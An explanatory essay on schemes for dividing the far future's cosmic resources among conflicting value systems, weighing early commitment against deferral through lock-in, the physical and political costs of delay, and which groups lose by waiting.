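# Partial, staged and escrowed commitments of the resources of the far future

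## What is to be divided, and the choice between committing and waiting

Partial, staged and escrowed commitments are schemes for sharing out the resources of space among people with conflicting values without settling the whole division at once. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have sketched them in essays, scenarios and forum posts. Nobody has tried one, and most of the numbers in the proposals are only illustrative.

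A civilisation able to settle other galaxies could make a binding division of all future resources now (full commitment) or divide nothing until some later date or finding (full deferral). The schemes respond to this choice. The resources would be divided among value systems. A value system here is a view of what is worth doing with resources, together with the people or agents who act on that view, such as a church and its members or a group of utilitarians.

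### Cosmic resources

Cosmic resources are the energy, matter and computing capacity that a civilisation could draw from the galaxies within its reach. The definition includes computing capacity because many writers on the subject expect future minds to run on computers, which would convert energy and matter into thought, experience and years of life.

Almost all of these resources lie outside the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that probes from Earth could reach about 10 billion galaxies, each with around 100 billion stars. That is 10²¹ stars, only one of which is in the solar system. Most of the Sun's energy also goes unused at present, since less than a billionth of it reaches Earth, as 80,000 Hours' profile *Space governance* notes. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) therefore treats dividing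 the solar system as a separate problem from dividing everything beyond it. A treaty on asteroids and orbital solar farms could decide which country dominates the others and still leave almost all the resources undivided.

Reaching other stars and galaxies appears to take surprisingly little energy. A probe would need to carry only enough information and machinery to build a settlement on arrival, with no passengers. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. The probes would reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade and most of the reachable galaxies in 30 billion years. Launching could therefore be quick even though arrival is slow, and rivals who start later would struggle to intercept probes moving that fast.

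Some authors expect all this soon because of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI systems can stand in for human researchers, a century of technological progress could happen in less than ten years. AI would speed up the research that improves AI, a feedback loop they call an intelligence explosion. Industry in space would follow, and decisions about galaxies would arrive within years or decades. 80,000 Hours calls its own version of this scenario very speculative and worries that later events will override anything people agree early on. *On owning galaxies* attributes to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others, the belief that shares in AI companies will soon buy moons and galaxies, and it doubts that property rights would survive the transition at all. That doubt is fair, though it bears more on who could enforce a division than on whether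 someone will attempt one.

### Lock-in

The timing matters because of lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations cannot change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adopts a more careful definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. This definition also covers rulers who could change course but never do.

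Past regimes have not lasted, because rulers die and their heirs want different things. AI could remove that limit. Forethought describes a dominant power that trains an AI system to understand and enforce a constitution, gives it control of the army and police, stores copies in several places, and periodically reloads the original to check that the working copies still share its aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude in *AGI and lock in* that institutions of this sort could pursue chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The distance between stars may also help such institutions last. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that a star system is easier to defend than to attack, since a cloud of dust would destroy most things approaching at interstellar speeds, but they know of no standard treatment of the question.

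Anyone who thinks the first division may be a mistake has reason to fear lock-in. But commitment depends on lock-in, because a share is worth little if a stronger neighbour can take it back next century.

### The case for committing now

Few people defend full commitment outright. The best arguments for it come from people who want some early agreements but would resist dividing everything.

The strongest of these arguments is about security, and Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates it with invented numbers. In its example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of pulling decisively ahead. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each power cares about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Measured in base-10 logarithms, the gamble is worth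 ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Each power would therefore prefer any deal that guaranteed it more than 100 units, and an even split would give it 5,000. Matching the value of the gamble for both powers takes only 200 units, which leaves a surplus of 9,800.

Waiting reduces the expected surplus. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90%, the surplus drops to 6,016 units, and at 99% it is 879. The odds could also move back towards even, and if both sides' estimates are honest, neither can predict which way they will move. But from any starting point, the surplus loses more when the odds move away from even than it gains when they move the same distance towards it.

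The result depends heavily on what the two powers want. If twice the resources were always twice as good for each of them, each would value the even gamble at 5,000.5 units. A deal would then have to give them 10,001 units in total, one more than there is. Leaving aside the losses from fighting, they would have nothing to gain from a deal.

Early division might also reduce fighting beforehand. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario meant as a recommendation and not a forecast, has a supplement on space governance. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a July 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, the supplement warns that people who expect a division by bargaining power will spend the intelligence explosion competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. The reply applies the same concern to the scenario's own ending, in which wealth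 from before advanced AI becomes permanent ownership of galaxies. If everyone permanently keeps whatever they hold at the time of division, everyone has reason to grab more before then. Early commitment therefore reduces the contest only if its terms do not reward whoever happens to be ahead.

Power is also widely spread today, so many governments, companies and voters would have some say in a commitment made now. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, points out that if only a few people end up with power, the correct moral view is less likely to be among those they hold. 80,000 Hours suggests that distant galaxies may even be easier to agree on than near ones, because governments discount such remote gains steeply and would give up little they value by looking generous, although it admits that this may not hold in practice.

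None of this amounts to dividing everything. Forethought's essay on early agreements suggests capping the share of an eventual claim that anyone could commit, perhaps at 10%, and ends by favouring a small set of deals with safeguards.

### The case for waiting

The case for full deferral starts from moral ignorance. People with very different outlooks agree today on health, wealth and freedom, but Forethought argues that this is largely because these things serve almost any goal. Once resources are abundant and each view can pursue exactly what it values, they stop agreeing. Similarly, two people who walk ten metres from the same spot are still close together whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart.

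People have divided things they did not understand before. *Carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal negotiated a treaty splitting the Americas between them within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493. They had no maps, and Columbus thought he had reached Asia. Forethought also cites the vouchers for shares of national wealth that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s. Most people sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders ended up with the wealth.

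The usual remedy is a long reflection, a proposed period in which civilisation is safe and works out its values before acting irreversibly. 80,000 Hours recommends making time for such reflection before any irreversible space settlement project. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists a temporary ban on acquiring or settling extraterrestrial resources among the ways to postpone lock-in, and MacAskill would also put expiry dates on early agreements. Waiting preserves option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. The physical loss from waiting looks small to these writers, since galaxies last for billions of years and most of the delays in question are much shorter.

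Keeping options open is worthwhile only if people learn in the meantime, and Forethought is not optimistic that they will end up agreeing. If there are no moral facts independent of anyone's outlook, people who start from different views and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusion. If there are such facts, they may seem so alien that few people will want to act on them. Values could also harden during the wait, which a moratorium on claiming galaxies would not prevent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* gives the examples of a zealot who edits his own mind so that no evidence can shake his faith, and of parents or companies that design the next generation to share their opinions.

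One defector is also enough to end the wait. 80,000 Hours concedes that serious delay can require more international agreement than anyone is likely to get, and some value systems would lose far more than others by waiting. Perhaps for these reasons, even advocates of waiting want a few things settled now. *Carving up the future* says it is much too soon to divide the solar system, but favors early agreement on which outcomes to rule out, such as immortal sadistic dictators.

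### Satiable and linear values, and moral trade

How far the two camps can both get what they want depends on how much they value extra resources. Under a satiable value system, a small amount of resources achieves nearly all the possible value, while under a linear one, twice the resources are always twice as good.

The standard example of satiable values is common-sense utopia. As Forethought describes it, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others, with very little suffering and with Earth a natural paradise. By ordinary moral standards, that is already most of the way to the best possible future, and another billion galaxies would add little. Value keeps rising with total wellbeing but never passes a ceiling. The standard example of linear values is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum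 of wellbeing, with no ceiling. Linear values need not be altruistic. Someone might want to collect galaxies, or to live a thousand times longer than a neighbour who owns a thousandth as much.

People can also move from one type to the other. Forethought notes that if bargaining happened now, many people might get most of what they want from goods whose appeal wears off quickly. Once they are very rich and have those goods, what they still want may grow in step with resources. This is another reason to favour early deals.

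Moral trade is an exchange between people with different moral views that each of them thinks makes the world better. For example, Annie cares a great deal about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar example on a cosmic scale in *Convergence and Compromise*. Most people want a common-sense utopia, and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies, so each side gets a future very close to the best it could imagine. If galaxies were all alike, the utilitarians would be giving up one part in ten billion.

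Two linear value systems cannot strike such a bargain, because every galaxy that goes to one is lost to the other. They might find a hybrid use that serves both, such as a society of beings who are blissful and wise. Forethought thinks this is unlikely to achieve much, since the most efficient use of a galaxy is probably very specific on each view. Superficial similarity can even reduce the room for trade, as two groups who worship different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them to extract resources from someone who cares.

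### Four devices and a worked example

The designs between commitment and deferral combine four devices. A floor share guarantees a value system a minimum amount of resources, whatever anyone decides later. A reserve is a region that nobody may use until a later decision, or ever. The residual is whatever remains after floor shares and reserves, and a trust puts it in escrow with a custodian, a third party who may release it only on stated conditions. A tranche is the portion of the residual that the custodian releases at one stage.

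The arithmetic from here on uses one invented example with five value systems. A, B and C are satiable, and 1% of all resources fully satisfies each of them. D and E are linear, each assigns no value to what the other would do, and they are equally likely to be right. The 1% is a round and generous number. It comes to about 100 million galaxies, whereas one galaxy is enough for Forethought's common-sense utopians.

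Suppose full commitment gives each of the five systems a fifth of the resources. A, B and C then hold 60% of the total but together have a use for only 3%. If they split the other 57% equally between D and E, those two have 48.5% each. Under full deferral, the outcome depends on how the wait ends.

| Outcome | A, B and C (each) | Whichever of D and E is right | The other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fifths, no trade | 20% | 20% | 20% |
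| Equal fifths, then trade | 1% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Deferral, right system prevails, A to C provided for | 1% | 97% | 0% |
| Deferral, wrong system takes everything | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If we count only the resources that go to the right linear system, waiting successfully is worth twice as much as dividing early and then trading. Waiting is therefore the better bet only if it succeeds more than half the time, and choosing between D and E at random after waiting would do no better than splitting now. A, B and C have less reason to wait, because 3% of resources would settle all their claims today, and waiting would gain them little and risk losing that share.

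## Estimating what delay costs

Waiting can lead to both physical and political losses. Galaxies drift out of reach and stars burn down regardless of any agreement, and somebody may break the agreement to wait. Astronomers can estimate the physical loss fairly well, but any figure for the political loss is an assumption, because there is no measured failure rate for a treaty about galaxies. The two are easier to compare if both are expressed as the fraction of all reachable resources lost, on average, per year of waiting.

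### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the physical loss from delay as a number of lives never lived. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies around the Milky Way, holds about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposed that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ lives at a time, so each century of delay loses about that many lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. If the inhabitants had to be biological, with ten billion around each star, the loss would still exceed ten trillion lives a second.

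Despite the losses from delay, Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety before speed. A delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what the galaxies could support, while a catastrophe that prevents settlement loses all of it. Reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The same conclusion holds for views that also value friendship or beauty, provided they do not count a life for less because it comes later or because many other people are also happy.

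The choice between dividing resources now and dividing them later depends on the fraction that would be lost by waiting. The enormous absolute numbers appear on both sides of the comparison, so they cancel.

### Receding galaxies

The expansion of space is accelerating, so even light that leaves Earth today can reach only galaxies now within about 16.5 billion light years. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls this region the affectable universe. Its radius shrinks by about one light year per year, and since volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the volume shrinks by roughly 3 parts in 16.5 billion each year. Ord gives the yearly loss as about one part in 5 billion, or three galaxies out of some 20 billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a total half as large, but the fraction lost does not depend on the total.

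| Length of wait | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Number of galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% | about 300 |
| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | about 3,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | about 3 million |
| 1 billion years | about 20% | 3 to 4 billion |

After 10 billion years, about 80% of what is reachable now would be out of reach. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, would still be reachable.

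Probes travelling at 10% of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the volume reachable at light speed. But the share lost to delay is almost the same at any speed above 2% of light speed. Ord points out that waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the probes faster by one part in 5 billion, or improves what people do with each galaxy by the same proportion.

All this assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the dark energy that accelerates the universe's expansion keeps a constant density. In that model, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density is −1. The measurements available to Ord put the ratio within about 10% of −1, and any value between −1 and −1/3 gives roughly similar results. Above −1/3, there would be no limit on how many galaxies a probe could eventually reach, and delay would matter less. Below −1, expansion would one day tear apart galaxies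 and even atoms, so everything would have to be done before then.

### Wasted starlight

Stars also burn their fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy. The Sun has about five billion years left, so a year of waiting loses about one part in five billion of its remaining light, similar to the fraction lost each year as galaxies recede. The smallest red dwarfs burn for trillions of years, so they lose a far smaller share each year.

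Even this probably overstates the loss, because collecting starlight is an inefficient way to get energy from a star. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light. Matter spiralling into a black hole turns about 5.7% of its mass into light, according to Ord, who thinks this might be a much better source if engineers could manage it. At that efficiency, a year of unused sunlight is about one part in 800 billion of the energy that the Sun's mass could supply. Much of the light from distant stars will be wasted in any case, since probes will take billions of years to arrive.

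Leaving resources idle might even increase the amount of computation they can support. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years the background radiation would be at a trillionth of its current temperature, so the same energy might support a trillion times as much computation. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since hardware may not work at such temperatures, and notes that other physicists have questioned the strategy. Still, for a patient value system that favors computation, the loss from delay comes mainly from failing to reach a galaxy in time, and hardly at all from leaving it unused after arrival.

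### The chance that the wait collapses

If an agreement to wait breaks down, the default is "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs a resource and can defend it owns it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes the likely result, in which people race to claim as much as they can and may burn the energy of the stars they hold to launch more probes or push them closer to the speed of light. The essay leaves open how much this would waste. In the worst case, it could use up much of the possible value and favour "locust" value systems, which are concerned only with acquiring and consuming. A seizure would be very hard to undo, since news of a galaxy's conquest might take millions of years to reach its neighbours.

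In the simplest model of this risk, the agreement has a fixed chance *h* of collapsing each year, so its chance of lasting *t* years is (1 − *h*)ᵗ. The two rates below are only illustrations.

| Length of wait | Chance of survival at 1% a year | Chance of survival at 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% | 99% |
| 100 years | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 years | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 years | effectively none | 0.005% |

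In the earlier example with the linear value systems D and E, waiting beat early division only if it succeeded more than half the time. If a seizer would do nothing of value to anyone else, the wait can last at most 69 years at an annual hazard of 1%, or 693 years at 0.1%. Even these limits are too generous, because they assume that people will find the right answer in the meantime.

The result depends heavily on who seizes the resources. If it were always D or E, with equal chances, the right system would do about as well on average as under early division, though the satiable A, B and C would probably still lose their shares. But a free-for-all favors parties that are fast and want a lot, and I see no reason to expect whoever is right to be like that.

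An early division could collapse too, since the doubts about existing property rights in *On owning galaxies* apply equally to new ones. The political loss from waiting therefore comes only from the extra risk it adds. If a division had a 0.5% chance of failing each year and a moratorium 1%, then after a century the moratorium would be about 60% as likely as the division to have survived, a much smaller loss than the 37% in the table suggests.

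### Why the hazard may not stay constant

A constant hazard makes the calculation easy, but the real hazard would probably change over time. Forethought compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. New technology would stop upsetting the balance of power once there was nothing important left to invent. The methods that could lock in a regime could also preserve a treaty, if two countries aligned all their military and police AI systems with it and could verify this by inspecting each other's systems. The yearly hazard of such a treaty might be close to zero, but both sides could also be stuck with it after they came to regret it.

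Forethought argues that the United States and China would probably find out if the other started racing ahead, so they would face the same choice repeatedly and could answer cheating in kind. This makes cooperation much easier to sustain than in a single bargain, at least until one side can win outright before the other responds.

Uncertainty about the hazard also makes an agreement more likely to survive for a long time than the average hazard implies. Suppose the annual chance of collapse is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. Averaging the survival chances in the two cases gives the agreement an 18% chance of lasting a millennium, nearly all of it from the case with the lower hazard. Using the average hazard of 0.55% would wrongly give 0.4%. If the agreement lasts a century, the probability that the hazard is the lower one rises from 50% to 71%.

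However, the hazard grows with the number of parties able to break the agreement. If ten governments and companies each had an independent 0.1% chance of breaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 1%. 80,000 Hours notes that a growing private space industry gives companies a reason to resist delay, and that governments worry about adversaries dominating space. Cheaper launches would add to both pressures.

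### Grabbing the solar system

A plan to delay decisions about distant galaxies could fail if one country or company took control of the solar system's resources first. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and is still powerful largely because of the land it inherited. In space there would be no inhabitants to conquer, so a country or company could take unclaimed asteroids and sunlight without making anyone poorer in absolute terms, and end up dominating everyone else without a war. Latecomers would also have to lift their equipment out of Earth's gravity while the leader was already building in space.

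A small head start could be enough to capture most of the Sun's output. Humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, by Ord's figures, and the Sun puts out 4 × 10²⁶ watts, a gap of about 45 doublings. Suppose a space industry starts at today's level and doubles every year, and a rival does the same but starts five years later. The rival stays 32 times smaller, and when all the sunlight is in use, after about 45 years, it holds 3%. If they had started together, each would have held half. The same five-year delay would lose about one part in a billion of the reachable galaxies.

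If the growth rate rises over time, the gap widens. In a toy model by MacAskill and Moorhouse, two economies follow the same accelerating curve, exp(*t*²), but one is one unit of time ahead. The leader is about 20 times larger at *t* = 1 and about 150 times larger at *t* = 2. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay constant.

Existing law offers only partial protection. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty rules out claims to own land on the Moon or asteroids, but lawyers still dispute the status of material extracted from them, as The Space Review's *The (not quite) definitive guide to the legal construct of “space resources”* explains. The United States takes a very permissive view of private extraction, according to Forethought.

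A moratorium on galaxies that leaves the solar system open would therefore become more likely to break down over time, because a party that outgrows the others has less and less reason to keep its word. Forethought would also delay large-scale use of resources inside the solar system, perhaps through rules that take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy has reached 1% of the size of Earth's. This would address the problem, but the parties would have to give up much more, something like a billionfold increase in energy within their own lifetimes, and they could gain just as much by cheating.

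### Which loss is larger

If a collapse would destroy everything of value, one year at a 1% annual risk of collapse loses as much on average as 50 million years of galaxies receding out of reach. At a 0.1% risk, one year loses as much as 5 million years of recession. If a collapse would destroy only a tenth of the value, a year at a 0.1% risk would still lose as much as 500,000 years of recession.

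The political loss therefore exceeds the physical loss over decades, centuries and even a million years, unless the hazard falls below about one in 5 billion a year. It might fall that far after a dangerous early period. If the hazard is 1% a year for a century and then zero, the early risk alone removes 63% of the expected value, and receding galaxies would take several billion years to remove as much. Small improvements in security are therefore extremely valuable to a designer. Cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.9% a year over that century would raise the chance of survival by four percentage points, enough to offset the loss from roughly 200 million years of physical delay.

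These comparisons assume that it makes no difference when good things happen, or to whom. If we discount the future by 1% a year, a century's delay loses 63% of the value, even if the agreement is perfectly safe. Bostrom also discusses person-affecting views, on which what matters is the people who exist or will exist anyway, and it is no loss if possible people are never born. If some people alive today could survive to enjoy the resources of space, anyone who holds such a view has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age first, which favours speed.

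Roughly 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or about 0.75%. On a person-affecting view that counts each of those deaths as a lost share of the future, a year's delay loses over seven times as much as a political hazard of 0.1% a year, and nearly as much as a hazard of 1%. These deaths count against waiting only if the wait also delays the medicine that would keep people alive. A moratorium confined to distant galaxies need not delay it, but a general slowdown in AI or industry might.

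## Finding the value systems that lose by waiting

An agreement to divide nothing for a century favours whoever will be in a better position at the end of it, even though every value system equally receives nothing in the meantime. During that century people will die, beliefs will change, and some groups will gain power over others, so a division made then would differ from one made today.

To look for value systems that would lose by waiting, a designer can estimate what each would get from dividing the resources now and from dividing them after the wait. The estimates should use the standards each system's members hold today, because the wait might change those standards. A loss counts against deferral only if deferral causes it, so it doesn't count if a church would lose its members under either plan.

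### People alive now, and views that discount the future

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the case for haste on behalf of people who already exist, who have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that superintelligent AI could develop medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately would then give people a higher life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain, so they should prefer earlier launch dates than the young and comfortable.

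These figures are for a delay to AI, but a moratorium on committing galaxies need not delay the medicine. If the risk of death stayed constant at a level that gives people 40 more years on average, as today, about 8% of people now alive would survive a 100-year wait. With the medicine Bostrom assumes, 93% would, and about half would survive 1,000 years.

Few of them could use a galaxy anyway. Andromeda, the nearest large one, is 2.5 million light years away, so nothing from it could reach a person with 1,400 years to live. Waiting hurts them mainly because they can't trade a claim to a galaxy for something like medicine until they hold one. Forethought notes that some groups would value getting tradeable goods soon, for instance to help people now alive, while others would not mind when they got them.

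Views that discount the future can lose a lot by waiting. At 3% a year, the middle rate in Bostrom's models, a share delivered in a century is worth about a nineteenth of the same share today. But in those models, discounting by itself makes it better to launch later, because it barely reduces the weight of the risk of dying soon but greatly reduces the weight of the extra centuries of life. Discounting favours an earlier launch if life afterwards would be much better than life now. Someone who discounts the future might also prefer to wait if negotiating over galaxies today could start a war.

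A designer can put these views on the list without sharing them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom declines to endorse the focus on existing people as the correct stance overall, but thinks it might deserve a caucus in a "moral parliament".

### Traditions that expect to dissolve

Polygamy was a defining practice of the Mormon Church until the US government pressed the church to end it. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought uses this example to show how outward conformity can turn into belief. If Americans in 1880 had agreed to divide a large prize in 1980, hardly anyone would have been left to claim a share for polygamous Mormonism.

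Other traditions might expect the same to happen to them. According to the World Values Survey, which Forethought cites, societies tend to move from traditional to secular values as they industrialise. AI advisers that can answer any theological argument might speed this up. But Forethought doubts the trend has to continue. If liberal values spread because they helped economies grow, they could lose that advantage once human labour has no economic value.

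People can also reflect without questioning everything. Politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and believers could choose AI advisers that reason only within their faith. Forethought suspects that most people today would dismiss open-ended moral reflection as senseless, expect it to change little, or see the person they would become as undesirably alien. A tradition might therefore survive a long wait quite well if its members can reflect on their own terms. A scheme that gives resources only to people who have completed an approved course of reflection is a much greater threat to it.

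Early division protects a doctrine less than its believers may hope, because unless they launch their probes at once, they can still change their minds and spend their share on something else. They could prevent this by binding the share to the doctrine, but that would lock in one generation's beliefs.

### Groups whose power will fall

Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the supply chain for advanced computer chips. Forethought expects this to give them substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, when chips are the bottleneck and new factories are slow to build. They would lose much of that power if the leading country learned to make everything itself. Workers are in a similar position, because striking gives them no leverage once machines do the work. AI researchers can now influence companies by choosing where to work, but they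 will lose most of that influence once AI automates their research.

Suppose the chip-making countries could insist on 10% of cosmic resources today but only 1% in fifty years. If they waited, they would lose nine percentage points, but someone else would gain them. A death, or a galaxy drifting out of reach, has no such offsetting gain. Owning lithography machines also gives these countries only a weak moral claim to cosmic resources. The workers' loss is more troubling, because workers are most of humanity and excluding them would leave far fewer values represented.

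Whether either group loses by waiting depends on whether an early deal could be enforced. The deal would have to bind the stronger party long after it had stopped needing chips or workers. Forethought thinks superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, in which case bargaining early would be valuable. Without such contracts, the stronger party would probably break its promise once the group lost its leverage, and the group would end up with about the same as if it had waited. The group might do better to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one. Forethought, for example, proposes that democratic allies of the United States build more data centres and chip factories of their own.

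### Satiable people who become rich

The satiable systems A, B and C in the earlier example never want more than 1% of resources. Real people may not have such a clear limit. Someone might want a safe home and a long life above all, but still slightly prefer owning more galaxies, however many they already have.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in *Convergence and Compromise* that timing matters a great deal when such people bargain. They use Nash bargaining, a standard model in which the parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. They give no figures, but an invented case illustrates how large the effect could be. Suppose a majority gets 99 points of satisfaction from the first 1% of resources and one more point spread evenly over the rest, while a group of utilitarians gets satisfaction in proportion to its share. Without a deal, neither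 side gets anything.

If they bargain now, the product is largest when the majority takes 1%, because a larger share would barely help the majority and the utilitarians would lose the full value of whatever they gave up. If they wait until economic growth on Earth has given the majority everything that the first 1% would have provided, the majority can gain only the last point of utility from space, and that gain rises steadily with its share. Both sides then value space linearly, so the product is largest when they split it equally.

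| Time of bargain | Majority's share | Majority's satisfaction | Utilitarians' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 99 out of 100 | 99% |
| After the majority becomes rich | 50% | about 99.5 out of 100 | 50% |

The utilitarians lose almost half of all resources by waiting, while the satiable majority, who could have traded with them, gain half a point. The majority would also do better to settle now if there were more than about a 0.5% chance that growth never reached them and the wait left them with nothing.

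The example assumes that rich people's remaining wants compete with what the utilitarians want. Forethought offers some weak evidence for this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Rich people might spend extra wealth on shrines to themselves, or on a larger work of galactic art than a rival has. No division of resources could satisfy two rivals who each want the larger work.

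Altruists with linear values could also lose in another way. Few people now care about resources on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruistic. Forethought's rough guess is that, when bargaining takes place, altruists will be ten times as common among people with linear wants as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, then one in 100 people with linear wants is. If wealth gave everyone linear wants, that share would fall to one in 1,000, and the altruists would have far more rivals for the same galaxies.

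### The gainers

Patient people gain from a long wait if they can save during it. If they start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they would catch up with everyone else combined in about 230 years. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) finds a similar pattern among donors who fund a shared good. In the simplest cases, the patient donors spend nothing early on and the impatient ones spend nothing later.

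But patience can serve any goal. As Forethought notes, people who give the future full weight might be selfish or devoted to a mistaken ideology. Their savings would also gain them nothing if resources were eventually divided by population rather than wealth. To make deferral closer to neutral, a designer could therefore fix the basis for claims at the start, so that a century of saving does not buy a larger share.

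People who value untouched nature benefit from a full deferral as soon as it begins. While it lasts, every galaxy outside the Milky Way is in effect a nature reserve, whereas an early division into equal fifths would let them protect only 20% of the total. How much they value this depends on whether they care about each year that a region stays wild or only about whether it stays wild permanently. In the second case, they would prefer a small permanent reserve to a moratorium that ends with mining everywhere.

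### Does a view that would not survive reflection have a complaint?

Some of these losses may not deserve a remedy. If a view disappears because its holders have thought harder, waiting might look like a way of correcting a mistake. The argument goes like this:

1. People can complain about a division only if it deprives them of something they have reason to want.
2. What they have reason to want is whatever they would want after good reflection, with full information and no errors of reasoning.
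3. The holders of a certain view would give it up after good reflection.
4. They therefore have no reason to want resources for that view, and cannot complain if a delay leaves it without a share.

The argument is plausible in simple cases. If a customer asks for a medicine only because she has misread the label, the pharmacist doesn't wrong her by refusing to sell it. The second premise extends this to values in general. The underlying theory is that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. Carlsmith (2021) calls this idealizing subjectivism in *On the limits of idealized values*.

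However, the third premise may have no definite truth value. Reflection has what Forethought calls free parameters, choices that the idea of thinking carefully does not settle. People may differ in how much weight they give to intuitions relative to simple theories, which arguments they find persuasive, how they resolve contradictions, and how far from their starting point they are willing to go. A faith could survive reflection under only some of these choices. Carlsmith has been sympathetic to idealizing subjectivism but concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, it cannot supply a single authoritative standard.

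A moral realist, who believes in moral facts independent of anyone's outlook, could answer that good reflection is whatever leads to those facts. The third premise could then be definitely true. But the second would become harder to defend as an account of what people themselves want, since they might not care about the moral truth. In an everyday example from Forethought, you might suspect that after countless years of ethical thought, you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests special importance. Few people would treat their partner differently because of that suspicion.

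The people who run the reflection could also bias it. Forethought expects AI companies to favour models that make predictable moral judgements and avoid controversy, which would push the advice towards the status quo. Some ideas may spread because they are catchy, whether or not they are true. Supporters of each view also stand to gain when other views fail, because that leaves more resources for their own. So if a view dies out during a long wait, that is only weak evidence that it deserved to. The Mormons, for example, changed their minds about polygamy after years of federal pressure.

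Even with a fair procedure, the people affected have claims now. Political philosophers have a similar dispute about when the state can justify its rules to citizens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, they disagree about how far to idealise citizens, that is, how much better informed and more rational to imagine them when deciding what reasons they have. The philosopher Jason Brennan objects that idealisation justifies rules to a hypothetical public while imposing them on the real one. But relying on actual agreement could make a regime legitimate even if its support rests mainly on bad reasons, as an earlier version of the entry warns.

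The argument works best when a claim depends on a factual mistake that anyone can check. If a group wants a particular star because it believes a habitable planet orbits there, and a telescope finds no planet, the group has lost nothing by waiting. Nobody can run a comparable test on a religion or a theory of justice. A designer could reasonably let checked facts reduce a claim, but not forecasts of what its holders would eventually think.

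### Early payment, vetoes and compensation

The simplest remedy is to guarantee the likely losers a share at the start. In the five-system example, giving A, B and C 1% each leaves 97% for whichever of the linear systems D and E turns out to be right. Suppose the right system would otherwise take everything, and the wait has a 60% chance of succeeding. That system loses nothing on average if the guaranteed shares raise the chance of success to about 62%. They might well do so, because three of the five parties would have less reason to break the agreement. The right size for these shares is a separate problem.

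A veto uses no resources but gives every holder a way to obstruct. If each of the five systems had an independent 10% chance of blocking a reasonable proposal, the chance that at least one did so would be 41%. A narrow veto would be safer. It could cover the rules for reflection, which matter most to people who fear their tradition will dissolve, and bans on activities that a minority values highly and the majority merely dislikes. It should not cover the release date, because any holder could then demand concessions in exchange for letting the wait end.

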